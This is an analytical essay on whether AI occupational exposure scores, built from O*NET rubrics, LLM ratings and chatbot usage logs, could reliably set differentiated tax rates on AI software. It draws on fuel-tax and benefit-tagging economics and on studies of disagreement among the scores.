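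For models from 1988 to 1992 with at least 200 recorded retirements, the R-squared was 0.29, which happens to match the invented example. It was 0.18 for cars alone and 0.12 for trucks alone. For the 1990 model year, with the harm valued at 35.5 cents per gallon of gasoline, a separate, correct tax on each of 356 models would have been worth an estimated $3.47 billion more than a uniform tax. The best tax based on fuel consumption would have achieved $817 million, or 24%, of that gain.

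The fuel rating does badly because it leaves out how far each car is driven, which even a perfect rating would not capture. Exposure scores similarly leave out adoption and what happens to workers afterwards. Errors in the ratings mattered much less. An older government test overstated miles per gallon by amounts that varied across models, but it predicted a newer test's results with an R-squared above 0.97. A regulator who knew the old ratings ran high could correct for this and lose almost nothing.

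Extra categories help only when they provide information about what the existing measure misses. Setting separate standards for cars and trucks raised the R-squared by at most 0.013. Adding wheelbase and width raised it by 0.08 to 0.10, because size is related to how long vehicles last.

A schedule with more rates can also seem more accurate than it is. Jacobsen and colleagues tested electricity prices, where the ideal price follows the cost of generation hour by hour. Separate peak and off-peak prices had an R-squared of 0.04. A separate price for every combination of hour, weekday and month had an R-squared of 0.43, but it required 2,016 prices, each fitted to about four hours of the year's data. Some of the 0.43 comes from fitting prices to costs that were already known, and as Jacobsen and colleagues point out, real prices have to be set in advance. A legislature that wrote a detailed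 AI schedule from last year's job losses would have the same problem.

### When the result holds

The result requires that harm per dollar stays the same whatever the tax, that demand is linear in price, and that price responses are unrelated to the errors in the rates. The model also assumes a fixed set of products and no other market failure. Several of these conditions are doubtful for AI.

Harm per dollar probably isn't fixed, because displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to as more firms automate the same skill. A levy that slowed adoption would reduce the harm per dollar of the remaining use, which would change the right rates.

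Unequal price responses can matter a great deal, even when the scores stay the same. If buyers of the coaching tool were three times as sensitive to price as everyone else, the best rates would be 5 and 10, and a version of R-squared that weights applications by price response would fall to 0.09. If buyers of the customer-service agent were the more sensitive group instead, this R-squared would rise to 0.46.

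Substitution between products can make the true gain larger or smaller than the R-squared suggests. If buyers mostly choose among products with similar scores, the R-squared overstates the gain, because the tax can't influence those choices. For example, a call-centre manager deciding between a coaching tool and an agent faces the same tax rate on both. If buyers mostly choose among products with similar errors in their rates, the R-squared understates the gain. For the 1990 cars, Jacobsen and colleagues found that the first pattern lowered the captured share from 24% to 19%, and the second raised it to 27%. With substitution patterns based on actual car buyers, it was 23%.

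Refrigerators are a more extreme case. Their emissions depend on how the local power grid generates electricity, which a national tax on energy use ignores. The plain R-squared across three grid regions was 0.47, yet the tax captured 96% of the possible gain. The errors in the tax rates are similar for all refrigerators sold in a region, and almost every household buys one whatever the tax, so the errors hardly affect which one people choose. An AI levy may not have this advantage, because firms can do without the software and keep their staff, and a corrective levy is meant to influence that choice.

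### Random error in a score

Random rating mistakes shrink the spread between the best rates. Suppose the market contains many applications of each of the four kinds, in equal numbers, and a rater mislabels one in five at random. Among those marked high, 80% belong there and do 15 cents of harm on average. The other 20% do 5 cents on average, so the group averages 13. The group marked low averages 7. The best rates therefore move from 5 and 15 cents to 7 and 13, and the R-squared drops from 0.29 to 0.10.

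A government that charged 5 and 15 cents without knowing about the labeling mistakes would get only 6% of the possible gain. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, those rates would do no better than charging everyone 10 cents.

For a score with many values, the tax per point should be the tax an error-free score would justify, multiplied by the share of the score's variation that reflects real differences rather than rating errors. If two published scores are equally reliable, measure the same thing and have independent errors, the correlation between them estimates this share. At a correlation of 0.6, the tax per point should be 60% of its error-free level. If the scores share errors, perhaps because the same AI model produced both sets of ratings, the correlation will overstate the share.

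By contrast, Jacobsen and colleagues show that random error in measuring harm lowers the R-squared a researcher calculates but doesn't bias the estimated best rates, so the levy would work better than the R-squared suggests.

### Systematic error in a score

Systematic error follows a pattern, so averaging more ratings doesn't remove it. If it simply makes all the rates too high, it has little bearing on whether to set different rates. In the example, raising the rates from 5 and 15 to 10 and 20 increases the mean squared error from 62.5 to 87.5, but a single rate that is also 5 too high, at 15, gives 112.5.

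The error is much larger if the score puts the higher rate on the less harmful uses. Suppose the score measures how much a tool speeds up the people who use it, so the scan-marking and coaching tools score high and the other two uses score low. The government takes high scores to mean high harm and charges 15 cents for the tools and 5 cents for the other two. The tax on the customer-service agent, which does 25 cents of harm, is now 5 cents. The mean squared error is 187.5, more than twice what it was with a single rate.

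This score has an R-squared of 0.64, far higher than before, and separates harmful from harmless applications quite well. A government that understood the score would charge 2.5 cents for high scores and 17.5 cents for low ones. R-squared doesn't measure direction, so a legislature also needs to know whether a high score goes with more displacement or less.

### Missed and wrongly included cases

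Economists have studied a similar problem in welfare payments. In *The economics of "tagging" as applied to the optimal income tax*, Akerlof (1978) analyzed tagging, in which a government uses a characteristic such as age or employment status to identify people who are needy on average and gives them their own tax schedule. Paying $10,000 to each of 1,000 adults in a town costs $10 million, while paying only a tagged group of 100 costs $1 million. Akerlof argues that tagging allows relatively high payments with relatively low tax rates on additional earnings.

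An exposure score would be a tag on software, putting an application in the high-rate group because applications of that kind do more harm on average. Some applications would be wrongly left out of that group and others wrongly included. In the four-application example, the invoice software is left out, so it pays 5 cents despite doing 10 cents of harm, which costs society $125,000 a year. Including the coaching tool costs society $500,000 a year, because it pays 15 cents but does only 5 cents of harm.

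Akerlof's model allows for only one of these mistakes. *Imperfect Tagging Revisited* (Rehn 2007) explains that the model leaves out some needy people but never includes anyone by mistake. Later economists, including Donald Parsons, allowed for both mistakes, and the evidence supports them. Rehn cites an early study of American disability insurance which found that 20% of disabled people were refused and 20% of able people were accepted. A later study put wrongful refusals as high as 60%. That programme assesses applicants individually, whereas an exposure score is based only on a list of tasks, so a levy that uses one is unlikely to be more accurate.

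Tagging errors reduce the best payment to tagged people, much as scoring errors narrow the best spread of tax rates. In Rehn's example, four-fifths of people can work and each worker produces one unit of output. With an error-free test, everyone consumes 0.8 units, including those who can't work. If the test misses a fifth of disabled people and wrongly tags a fifth of able people, a tagged person who doesn't work gets 0.37 units and an untagged one gets 0.25, because the government has to keep the payment low enough that able people with a tag still prefer to work. If the test tagged able people more often than disabled people, the lack of a tag would be the better sign of disability, as with the score that rated the harmless tools high.

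A legislature may care more about one mistake than the other. *The Allocation of Benefits under Uncertainty* (1995) derives a rule for granting benefits that weighs the expected loss from refusing someone in need against the expected loss from paying someone who isn't. A legislature that cared more about lost jobs than lost productivity could similarly set the levy on the high-scoring group above that group's average harm. It should first check that the harm figures don't already include that concern, or it would count the same jobs twice.

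Kleven and Kopczuk (2011) argue in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits* that stricter tests can target benefits better but that their complexity puts some eligible people off claiming. A finer classification of AI applications would likewise mean more paperwork for firms that owe little tax. Akerlof's approach also works best when people can't easily change the tagged characteristic, such as age, whereas a software vendor may be able to change a product's description.

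### Three numbers

No single R-squared is high enough for every levy. A differentiated levy beats a single rate when

R² × (2k − k²) × G > C,

where G is what perfectly targeted rates would gain over the single rate and C is the extra cost of administration and avoidance. In the four-application example, G is $1.75 million. If C were $250,000, the score would need an R-squared of at least 0.14 at the best spread, or 0.19 if the government charged a spread half as wide again. The original score, at 0.29, would pass. With one label in five wrong, it would fail.

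The R-squared has to come from a regression of harm on the score, run at the level at which the levy sets its rates. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged mileage by type of car before running their regression, because accidents make identical cars last for different distances and no tax on new cars could account for that. Similarly, a study of individual workers may find a tiny R-squared even if the score predicts average harm well, because luck plays a large part in who loses a job. An R-squared across occupations is closer to what is needed, but it doesn't capture differences between applications aimed at the same occupation.

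The spread is how much more harm a dollar of AI spending does in high-scoring uses than in low-scoring ones. Evidence on job losses alone isn't enough to estimate it, because it also depends on how much firms spend on AI. If firms using AI in one occupation impose $100 million of costs on others through displacement, the harm is 10 cents per dollar if they spent $1 billion on that AI and 50 cents if they spent $200 million.

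The remaining number is the cost of administering the levy and of firms' efforts to avoid it. Jacobsen and colleagues could mostly ignore administrative costs because their policies adjusted existing taxes or prices, though they warn that these costs may matter elsewhere. A levy on AI uses would require officials to classify software and firms to report what they use it for, and some firms would reclassify their applications to pay the lower rate. In the example, even the best spread gains only $500,000 on $400 million of spending, so the single rate would be better if administration and avoidance cost more than an eighth of a cent per dollar of spending.

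## How exposure scores are built and turned into a tax rate

Researchers build every exposure score by comparing a description of work, usually from O*NET, with evidence about AI. That evidence may be expert opinion, progress on AI benchmarks, the text of patents, a rater's judgment of each task, or records of how people use a chatbot. Each score applies to a task or an occupation, but a levy requires a rate for a piece of software, so a tax authority would have to devise its own way to convert scores into rates.

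### Scores made before chatbots

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. After a workshop at Oxford University, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). A passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) describes this as "eyeballing" the O*NET tasks and job description. Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET variables related to three obstacles to computerisation: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. For social intelligence, a sketch in Osborne's slides puts dishwashers at the easily computerised end and public relations work at the other. Finally, Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model to the 70 labels and used it to give every occupation a probability.

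The labels apply to whole occupations, so nobody can divide the probability among the tasks in a job. An authority therefore could not use it to tax software for one part of the job.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans build their scores by linking AI's progress on benchmarks to the human abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. If AI improves at reading comprehension, scores rise most for the jobs that depend most on reading. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment by occupation, used their scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study more closely. It then adjusted its projections based on that research, not directly from the scores.

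Michael Webb compares the text of AI patents with the text of task descriptions, so an occupation scores high when its tasks resemble what inventors have patented. A tax authority could in principle match vendors' product descriptions to O*NET in the same way, although vendors could reword their descriptions to lower their scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses AI models to score about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much training data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. The index is meant to estimate what AI could eventually automate, so it is a poor guide to how much to tax software on sale today.

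### The task rubric

To apply their time-halving test, Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to imagine a worker of average expertise doing one task with AI and to choose among four labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The AI doesn't halve the time, or the quality drops.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone halves the time, as it might for translating a text or summarising a medium-length document.
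- **E2, exposure through further software.** The chatbot alone isn't enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be.
- **E3, exposure through images.** The saving depends on the AI's ability to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues count these tasks with E2.

"GPTs are GPTs" calls its 50% time-saving threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and says it was chosen because raters could interpret it easily. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 45%, the task therefore gets the same label as one AI can't help with at all.

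Eloundou and colleagues labelled O*NET's 2,087 work activities and some of its tasks for exposure, together with annotators who had previously reviewed AI outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 labelled all the tasks. The annotators mostly didn't know which occupations an activity came from, which matters because one activity can appear in very different jobs. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers who cash cheques at a counter and online merchants who send confirmation emails.

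An E2 label can describe a tool that replaces no workers. The rubric's own examples include software that suggests live replies to customer service agents and an allergist's prescribing, where the AI drafts and a human still makes the decision. The 2024 version of the study, which Autor (2024) reproduces in a handout, estimates that language models with added software could fully automate only 1.86% of tasks without human oversight, but could plausibly complete at least some component of more than 71% of tasks well.

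To turn labels into numbers, Eloundou and colleagues give each task a score β:

β = 0 for E0, δ for E2 or E3, and 1 for E1.

The integration weight δ is the credit a task gets for savings that depend on additional software. "GPTs are GPTs" uses ½ for its main measure and also reports results for 0 and 1. With the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 at δ = 0, 0.30 at δ = ½ and 0.46 at δ = 1.

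Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle the right value of δ, because it is a judgment about how much unrealised potential should count today. When they recalculated the original scores with different weights, the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rose from 5.5 million at δ = 0 to 74.1 million at δ = 1.

According to an earlier paper by the same team, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), the ILO's 2025 global index extends the rubric approach beyond the United States. The index combines AI predictions with surveys of workers. It would be more useful to a country that wanted its own levy than an index built on American job descriptions.

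### One occupation, step by step

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with each task weighted by its share of the job:

ε = π₁β₁ + π₂β₂ + π₃β₃ + …

Here π is a task's share of working time, and the shares add up to 1. The table applies this to a customer service representative with four tasks. The time shares and labels are invented, and δ is ½.

| Task | Share of time | Label | β | Share × β |
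|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and take orders | 50% | E2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Keep records of conversations | 20% | E1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Settle complaints | 20% | E2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Inspect returned goods | 10% | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | | 0.55 |

The occupation would score 0.20 with δ at 0 and 0.90 with δ at 1. The score of 0.55 doesn't mean that AI could do 55% of the job. Record-keeping scores 1 because a chatbot would at least halve the time it takes, but a representative might still spend nearly half as long on it as before.

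O*NET doesn't list the hours people spend on each task, so researchers have to estimate the time shares. Eloundou and colleagues avoid this by giving tasks that O*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. If inspecting returns were the only supplemental task here, the score would be 0.57. In *Across the Atlantic*, Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues take how often workers say they do a task in O*NET's surveys and convert it into a yearly count, then into a share. A two-minute note and a half-hour complaint therefore count equally each time they occur.

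### Scores from recorded use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built their measure of observed exposure from the use of Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula for a single task:

r = [at least 100 recorded work uses] × [β ≥ 0.5] × a

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The hundred uses amount to about 0.0025% of the recorded traffic. The feasibility filter, β ≥ 0.5, uses the original ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so even heavy use can't raise the score of a task that they labelled E0 in 2023. The automation weight a runs from 0.5 to 1:

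a = ½ + ½ × (n × s + p) / (n + p)

In this formula, n is the number of work conversations about the task in the Claude app, and s is the share of them in which Claude does the task instead of helping a person do it. The variable p is the number of uses through the API, the connection through which other software calls the model. All API use counts as automation.

Suppose the records for the same representative show 200 conversations and 800 API uses for answering questions, and 800 conversations and 200 API uses for record-keeping. A quarter of the conversations are automated in both cases. The weight for answering questions is ½ + ½ × (50 + 800)/1,000, or 0.925, and the weight for record-keeping is 0.70. Settling complaints scores 0 because it has only 60 uses. Inspecting returns has 150 uses, perhaps from people asking how to fill in the form, but it also scores 0 because of its E0 label.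 Weighted by time, the occupation scores 0.5 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.70, or about 0.60. Massenkoff and McCrory average their task scores in the same way, with time shares estimated by Claude.

The automation weight gives an agent that replaces staff more weight than a tool that assists them, which seems to be what a levy needs, but it can misclassify some tools. A call centre's coaching software, for example, would probably also reach the model through the API, and the formula would count it as fully automated. The records also leave out use of other companies' products. Raters gave the task of authorising drug refills a full score, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no use of Claude for it. Pharmacies might be using another company's software.

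Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They sorted each conversation into the 332 broader work activities that O*NET uses across occupations, once for what the user wanted and once for what the AI did. An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of the total. Its contribution to an occupation's score is then

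completion rate × scope share × importance to the occupation.

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the job, and the scope share is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If those are 80% and 50%, and the activity makes up 30% of an occupation, it adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. The occupation's total is the average of its user-side and AI-side scores. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against treating a high AI-side score as a sign of coming job losses or a high user-side score as a sign of higher wages.

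The 0.05% threshold was chosen because it leaves few occupations with all or none of their activities covered. This makes the score good for comparing occupations, but the level of every score depends heavily on the threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step" and report that the ranking of occupations barely changes when they make those calls differently. A stable ranking is enough for many research purposes, but a tax of a fixed number of cents per point also depends on the level of the score. Changing a threshold would therefore change the tax even if the ranking stayed the same.

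Scores also go out of date quickly. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a 2026 system that can browse the web and operate office software, and had seven AI models label every task. The models received recent news and research passages and had to base each label on the part of the task that takes the most time. One version of the index uses only these labels, and another weights the models to fit recorded Claude use. Both were released, and the method allows updates as evidence changes. A levy tied to the index would have to change its rates with each update or keep using an old version.

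### From a score to a rate

The closest thing to an official exposure table is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published with its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories classify occupations, not products, and combine several measures, including the one by Tomlinson and colleagues. According to TechInformed, a trade news site, the agency cautions that the categories don't separate automation from augmentation and are not forecasts of worker replacement.

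To tax a customer-support application, an authority would first need to list the tasks it performs. All figures in this example are invented. The application does three of the representative's four tasks and also helps callers with technical faults, which is the work of computer support staff. Employers pay representatives $1 billion a year in the market where the application is sold, and the authority can divide that sum among their tasks using the time shares above.

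| Task the application performs | Occupation | Wages for the task ($ million) | β | Wages × β ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and take orders | Customer service representatives | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Keep records of conversations | Customer service representatives | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Settle complaints | Customer service representatives | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Help callers with technical faults | Computer support staff | 200 | 1 | 200 |
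| Whole application | | 1,100 | 0.68 | 750 |

The application's score, e, is 750 divided by 1,100, or 0.68. If the levy is meant to match the harm from displacement, the tax on each dollar spent on the application should be

e × (W/S) × u × d × c.

W is the wage bill for the tasks, $1,100 million, and S is what firms spend on the application, say $200 million. Employers hand over a share u of the exposed work to the application, say 20%, and a share d of that ends in lost jobs or pay, say 50%. Each dollar of lost pay costs other people c, say 40 cents. The tax rate for a full point of exposure score is then (W/S) × u × d × c = 0.22, or 22 cents per dollar spent on the application. With a score e of 0.68, the tax would be 0.68 × 22, or about 15 cents per dollar.

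Each step involves a choice, even those that later draw on real data. The last column changes one choice at a time.

| Step | Figure used | Choice | Tax per dollar under another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the tasks | Four tasks in two occupations | Whether technical help counts | 11 cents without it |
| Label the tasks | Two E1, two E2 | How much time the AI saves | 20 cents if answering questions is E1 |
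| Set δ | ½ | Credit for savings that need further software | 8 cents at 0, 22 cents at 1 |
| Divide up the wages | Time shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% | How to estimate time | 14 cents with equal shares |
| Measure spending | $200 million | Whether installation and training count | 10 cents if they add $100 million |
| Predict adoption | 20% | Which forecast to use, and for which year | 7.5 cents at 10% |
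| Predict displacement | 50% | What counts as lost work or pay | 3 cents at 10% |
| Value the harm | 40 cents per dollar of lost pay | Which costs to other people count | 7.5 cents at 20 cents |

An authority that could estimate every figure for every application could calculate each tax directly, without a rate per point. A schedule avoids that work by applying one rate per point to all of them. This assumes that the wage bill per dollar of spending, adoption, displacement and its cost to others multiply to the same number for every application. If a rival product did the same tasks but cost firms $400 million, its tax would also be 15 cents per dollar, although its harm would be only 7.5 cents per dollar.

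The discount that δ applies to E2 tasks makes sense when nobody has built the software, but it is harder to justify for an application already on sale. If the application halves the time for all four tasks, each of them should arguably count as 1. Any application that halves the time on all its tasks would then score 1, and a schedule based on these scores would tax nearly everything at the same rate. Much of the variation in the published scores therefore comes from a discount that an authority taxing finished products might have to drop.

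### General-purpose models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single row in the application table. By the rubric's definition, it performs every E1 task, which is about 15% of the 19,265 tasks in the version of O*NET that Eloundou and colleagues used. A single row for it would contain nearly 3,000 tasks, from writing code to translating text, and its score would depend on how much customers use it for each task.

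Suppose an insurer spends $1 million on a general-purpose model. It uses 40% of that for replies to customers, which the schedule taxes at 15 cents per dollar, and 60% for modelling storm damage, taxed at 2 cents. The correct average rate is 7.2 cents. If the shares switch the next year, the average becomes 9.8 cents, even though the contract and the model are the same. A single rate for the model would be wrong for most customers, and would become wrong for others as their use changed. In the Copilot records, use broadened over nine months, with the number of user goals that made up three-quarters of activity rising from 20 to 28.

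The authority could instead tax each use separately, but classifying a single conversation is hard. Tomlinson and colleagues matched the average conversation to about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's side, and in 40% of conversations the two sets did not overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a jammed printer is doing maintenance, while the chatbot is doing technical support. These activities belong to different occupations, so the authority would have to decide which one to base the rate on. Human annotators who classified the same conversations agreed only moderately.

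General-purpose models are also used to build other products. If a vendor builds the customer-support application on one, the vendor's payments for the model are part of the application's cost, so a levy on both would tax the same computing twice. Exempting sales to software vendors would solve this only if the model's provider knew which customers were building products and which were using the model for their own customer support.

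## How far exposure scores agree with one another

*Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, in the Financial Times, reports that three models given the same instructions scored economists' exposure at 10% (GPT-4), just over 50% (GPT-5) and 80% (Claude). At the rate in the customer-support example, 22 cents per full point (100%) of exposure, the levy would add 2 cents to each dollar spent on software for economists under GPT-4's score, 11 cents under GPT-5's and almost 18 cents under Claude's.

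Two sets of scores can rank occupations in the same order but differ in their average or in the gaps between occupations' scores. The order determines which applications pay more, the gaps determine how much more, and the average determines how heavy the levy is overall.

### One rubric, several raters

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the rubric from "GPTs are GPTs" and the same O*NET tasks to three newer models: GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between the raters, and agreement fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the lowest rater put 14% of the average job's tasks at risk and the highest 51%, while the share of occupations at high risk ran from 3% to 51%. (Yin's opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates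 of AI job risk* (2026), gives the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations, but the working paper's abstract describes a gap in mean exposure.)

Some of the gap comes from models interpreting the question differently. The Financial Times reports that Claude gave high scores to jobs from chief executive to factory supervisor, apparently because it rated managing people as something AI can do, while Gemini scored the same jobs very low. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. The rubric doesn't settle such cases. For example, software might halve the time it takes a supervisor to schedule a crew's shifts if everyone accepts its plan, but save no time if the supervisor has to persuade each person.

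The choice of rater also changes the estimated harm. When Yin and her co-authors related the scores to individual workers' outcomes, the size of the effect varied 2.4-fold across raters. Across counties, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant.

In a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 and human raters agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time a task takes, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.223. Raters can often agree by chance because most tasks don't meet that threshold. Two raters who each passed a random 15% of tasks would agree on about 75% of all tasks. Even GPT-4's answers to two wordings of the rubric had a correlation of only 0.611.

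### Order is steadier than level

The best evidence on ranking comes from a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), which had nine models from three companies rate all 1,100 combinations of 44 work activities and 25 occupation groups. The study weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their own jobs. The mean score ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 across models, and the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Rankings varied much less, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81.

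A levy with a fixed cut-off, such as a higher rate for software aimed at jobs above 0.5, is especially fragile because scores can agree on ranking but differ in level. When Henseke and colleagues raised the time saving that counts as exposure from a quarter to a half, the share of jobs above 0.5 dropped from 29% to 4%, although the two versions ranked workers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a milder difference in level among three models used as raters. They gave a zero to nearly the same share of tasks, between 42.8% and 43.9%, but on tasks that passed the initial screen one model averaged 59.6 and the other two about 52.

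Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which is hard to reconcile with her own work with Burhan Ogut. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) analysed ratings by the same four models (the original GPT-4 and the three newer ones) and the older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. All five measures had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with a single common factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at about 0.8 or more. Averaging task scores by occupation smooths out many disagreements, which may explain part of the conflict.

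The Bureau of Labor Statistics handled the disagreement among exposure scores by using their rankings instead of their levels. It converted five published scores to percentile ranks, took the medians and sorted 831 occupations into four categories. For 75 occupations that at least one source did not cover, it predicted the missing ranks from the other sources. The bureau warns that "high" means high relative to other occupations, not high in absolute terms. The top category would therefore exist even if AI displaced nobody. A careers adviser loses little by using relative categories, but a tax authority could not tell from them how far apart its rates should be.

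### What the scores agree about

Much of the agreement between exposure scores may come from how cognitive or manual an occupation is, rather than from AI specifically. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared published scores across 773 occupations with indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires. The index by Felten and colleagues and the GPT-4 scores from Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Their correlations with the manual index were −0.91 and −0.83, so manual ability alone predicts 83% of the variation in the first and 69% in the second. Occupations with higher scores also pay better, but for both measures this relationship became negative once Rai controlled for cognitive content.

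Webb's patent-based score, by contrast, is almost unrelated to the other two, and its correlation with the cognitive index is only 0.13. Ogut and Yin found a correlation of 0.07 between Webb's score and the factor the other scores share. Neither result shows that Webb's score is better, and Rai does not test its validity.

Language models work mostly with text, so an accurate score should be higher for cognitive work. Separating office work from manual work is relatively easy, but it would help little in setting a levy because most of the software taxed is aimed at offices. An authority would have to choose rates for customer service, legal research and invoice processing, which are all office work.

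Exposure rankings are less consistent within office work. The British study places higher managers, professionals and technicians at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, and lower managers, associate professionals and clerks at the 65th, but two of the nine models reverse this order. Media professionals rank anywhere from 1st to 15th among 78 occupations, partly because the survey covered only 34 media professionals. The three lowest-ranked occupations, all manual, always rank in the bottom eight.

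### The 2023 scores against a 2026 index

Mouchel and colleagues show what an update would change. For their 2026 index, seven open-weight models labelled 18,796 task-occupation pairs. The table shows how many million American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 as the integration weight δ rises from no credit to full credit for savings that need further software.

| δ | 2023 scores | 2026 index, model labels only | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
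|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The update raises the count at low values of δ and lowers it at high ones. In the 2023 ratings, 41.4% of tasks fall in the classes that depend on further software or images, compared with 12% to 24% in the newer models' ratings. The 2023 scores therefore depend far more on the choice of δ than the newer ones do.

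At the usual δ of ½, the rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the fitted index is 0.91 across 923 occupations, but some occupations' scores change greatly. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. At 22 cents per point, the tax on software for court reporters would drop from 21 cents per dollar to under 5, and the tax on software for paralegals would rise from 12 to 19. Mouchel and colleagues had no independent human labels to check which scores are more accurate.

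The revision also shifts exposure toward higher-paid workers. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, 4.7% are in occupations that score above 0.5 under the 2023 scores, compared with 0.5% under the fitted index. Some of that shift reflects who uses Claude. A levy with a cut-off at 0.5 would protect almost no low-paid workers because of this change in method.

Recorded use provides a weak outside check on the scores. Across 756 occupations, recorded Claude use has a correlation of 0.640 with the 2023 scores (R² = 0.41) and 0.686 with the fitted index (R² = 0.47). The figures for the 2023 scores are probably too high, because the record counts any task that the 2023 ratings labelled E0 as unused. Among tasks the 2023 ratings label feasible, the ratings barely predict which ones people bring to Claude. Given one used task and one unused task, they rate the used one higher 54% of the time, counting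 ties as half, compared with 50% for chance and 64% to 67% for the new models.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey and found that exposure scores only partly predict AI adoption across the workforce. Using AI is also not the same as job loss. Suppose a score predicts harm only through use, and use predicts half of the variation in harm. The two R-squared values then multiply, so a score that predicts 47% of the variation in use predicts about 24% of the variation in harm. In the four-application example, that would still exceed the 14% needed to cover the levy's extra costs, but only with the best spread of tax rates.

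### Whose use the logs record

Scores built from recorded use avoid some of the rater's judgement but depend on who a platform's customers are. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but account for 32% of consumer and 52% of enterprise conversations with Claude. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

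Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure by Massenkoff and McCrory ten times, keeping the task ratings and the regression the same and changing only the source of the conversation shares. They used several releases of Claude data and data from Microsoft's Copilot. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied 1.9-fold. Replacing Claude's consumer traffic with its enterprise traffic reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that reported both. Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the mix of users. The two channels may also partly reflect different ways of using AI, since enterprise traffic comes from software calling the model and consumer traffic comes from people typing.

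Reweighting the scores to match each occupation's share of the workforce shrank the estimated effect by 93% for the Claude-based measure and by 42% for Copilot. In a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the reweighted ranking does not identify as exposed. The correction adjusts only for which occupations appear on a platform. It doesn't establish whether platform users use AI for the same tasks as their colleagues, and it can't account for workers whose employers have already replaced them.

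Different usage logs also produce exposure scores with very different spreads. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) derived occupation scores from Claude data and from ChatGPT data. The Claude-based scores averaged 14.5% and ranged from 5% to 62%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The ChatGPT-based scores averaged 32.7% and ranged from 27% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Part of the difference arises because the ChatGPT scores rest on 41 broad work activities and the Claude scores on 17,659 tasks. A levy of one cent per point would vary sharply across occupations under the Claude scores but be almost uniform under the ChatGPT scores.

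### How scores age

The 2023 scores are still widely used in 2026. Lund and colleagues chart studies by universities, research organisations, governments and AI companies that build on them. They estimate that the leading models' results on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI rose by about 26% over the same period. The O*NET task list has also changed, with tasks re-rated, dropped and added in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the official categories in August 2026, but three of its five sources are capability measures that assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023.

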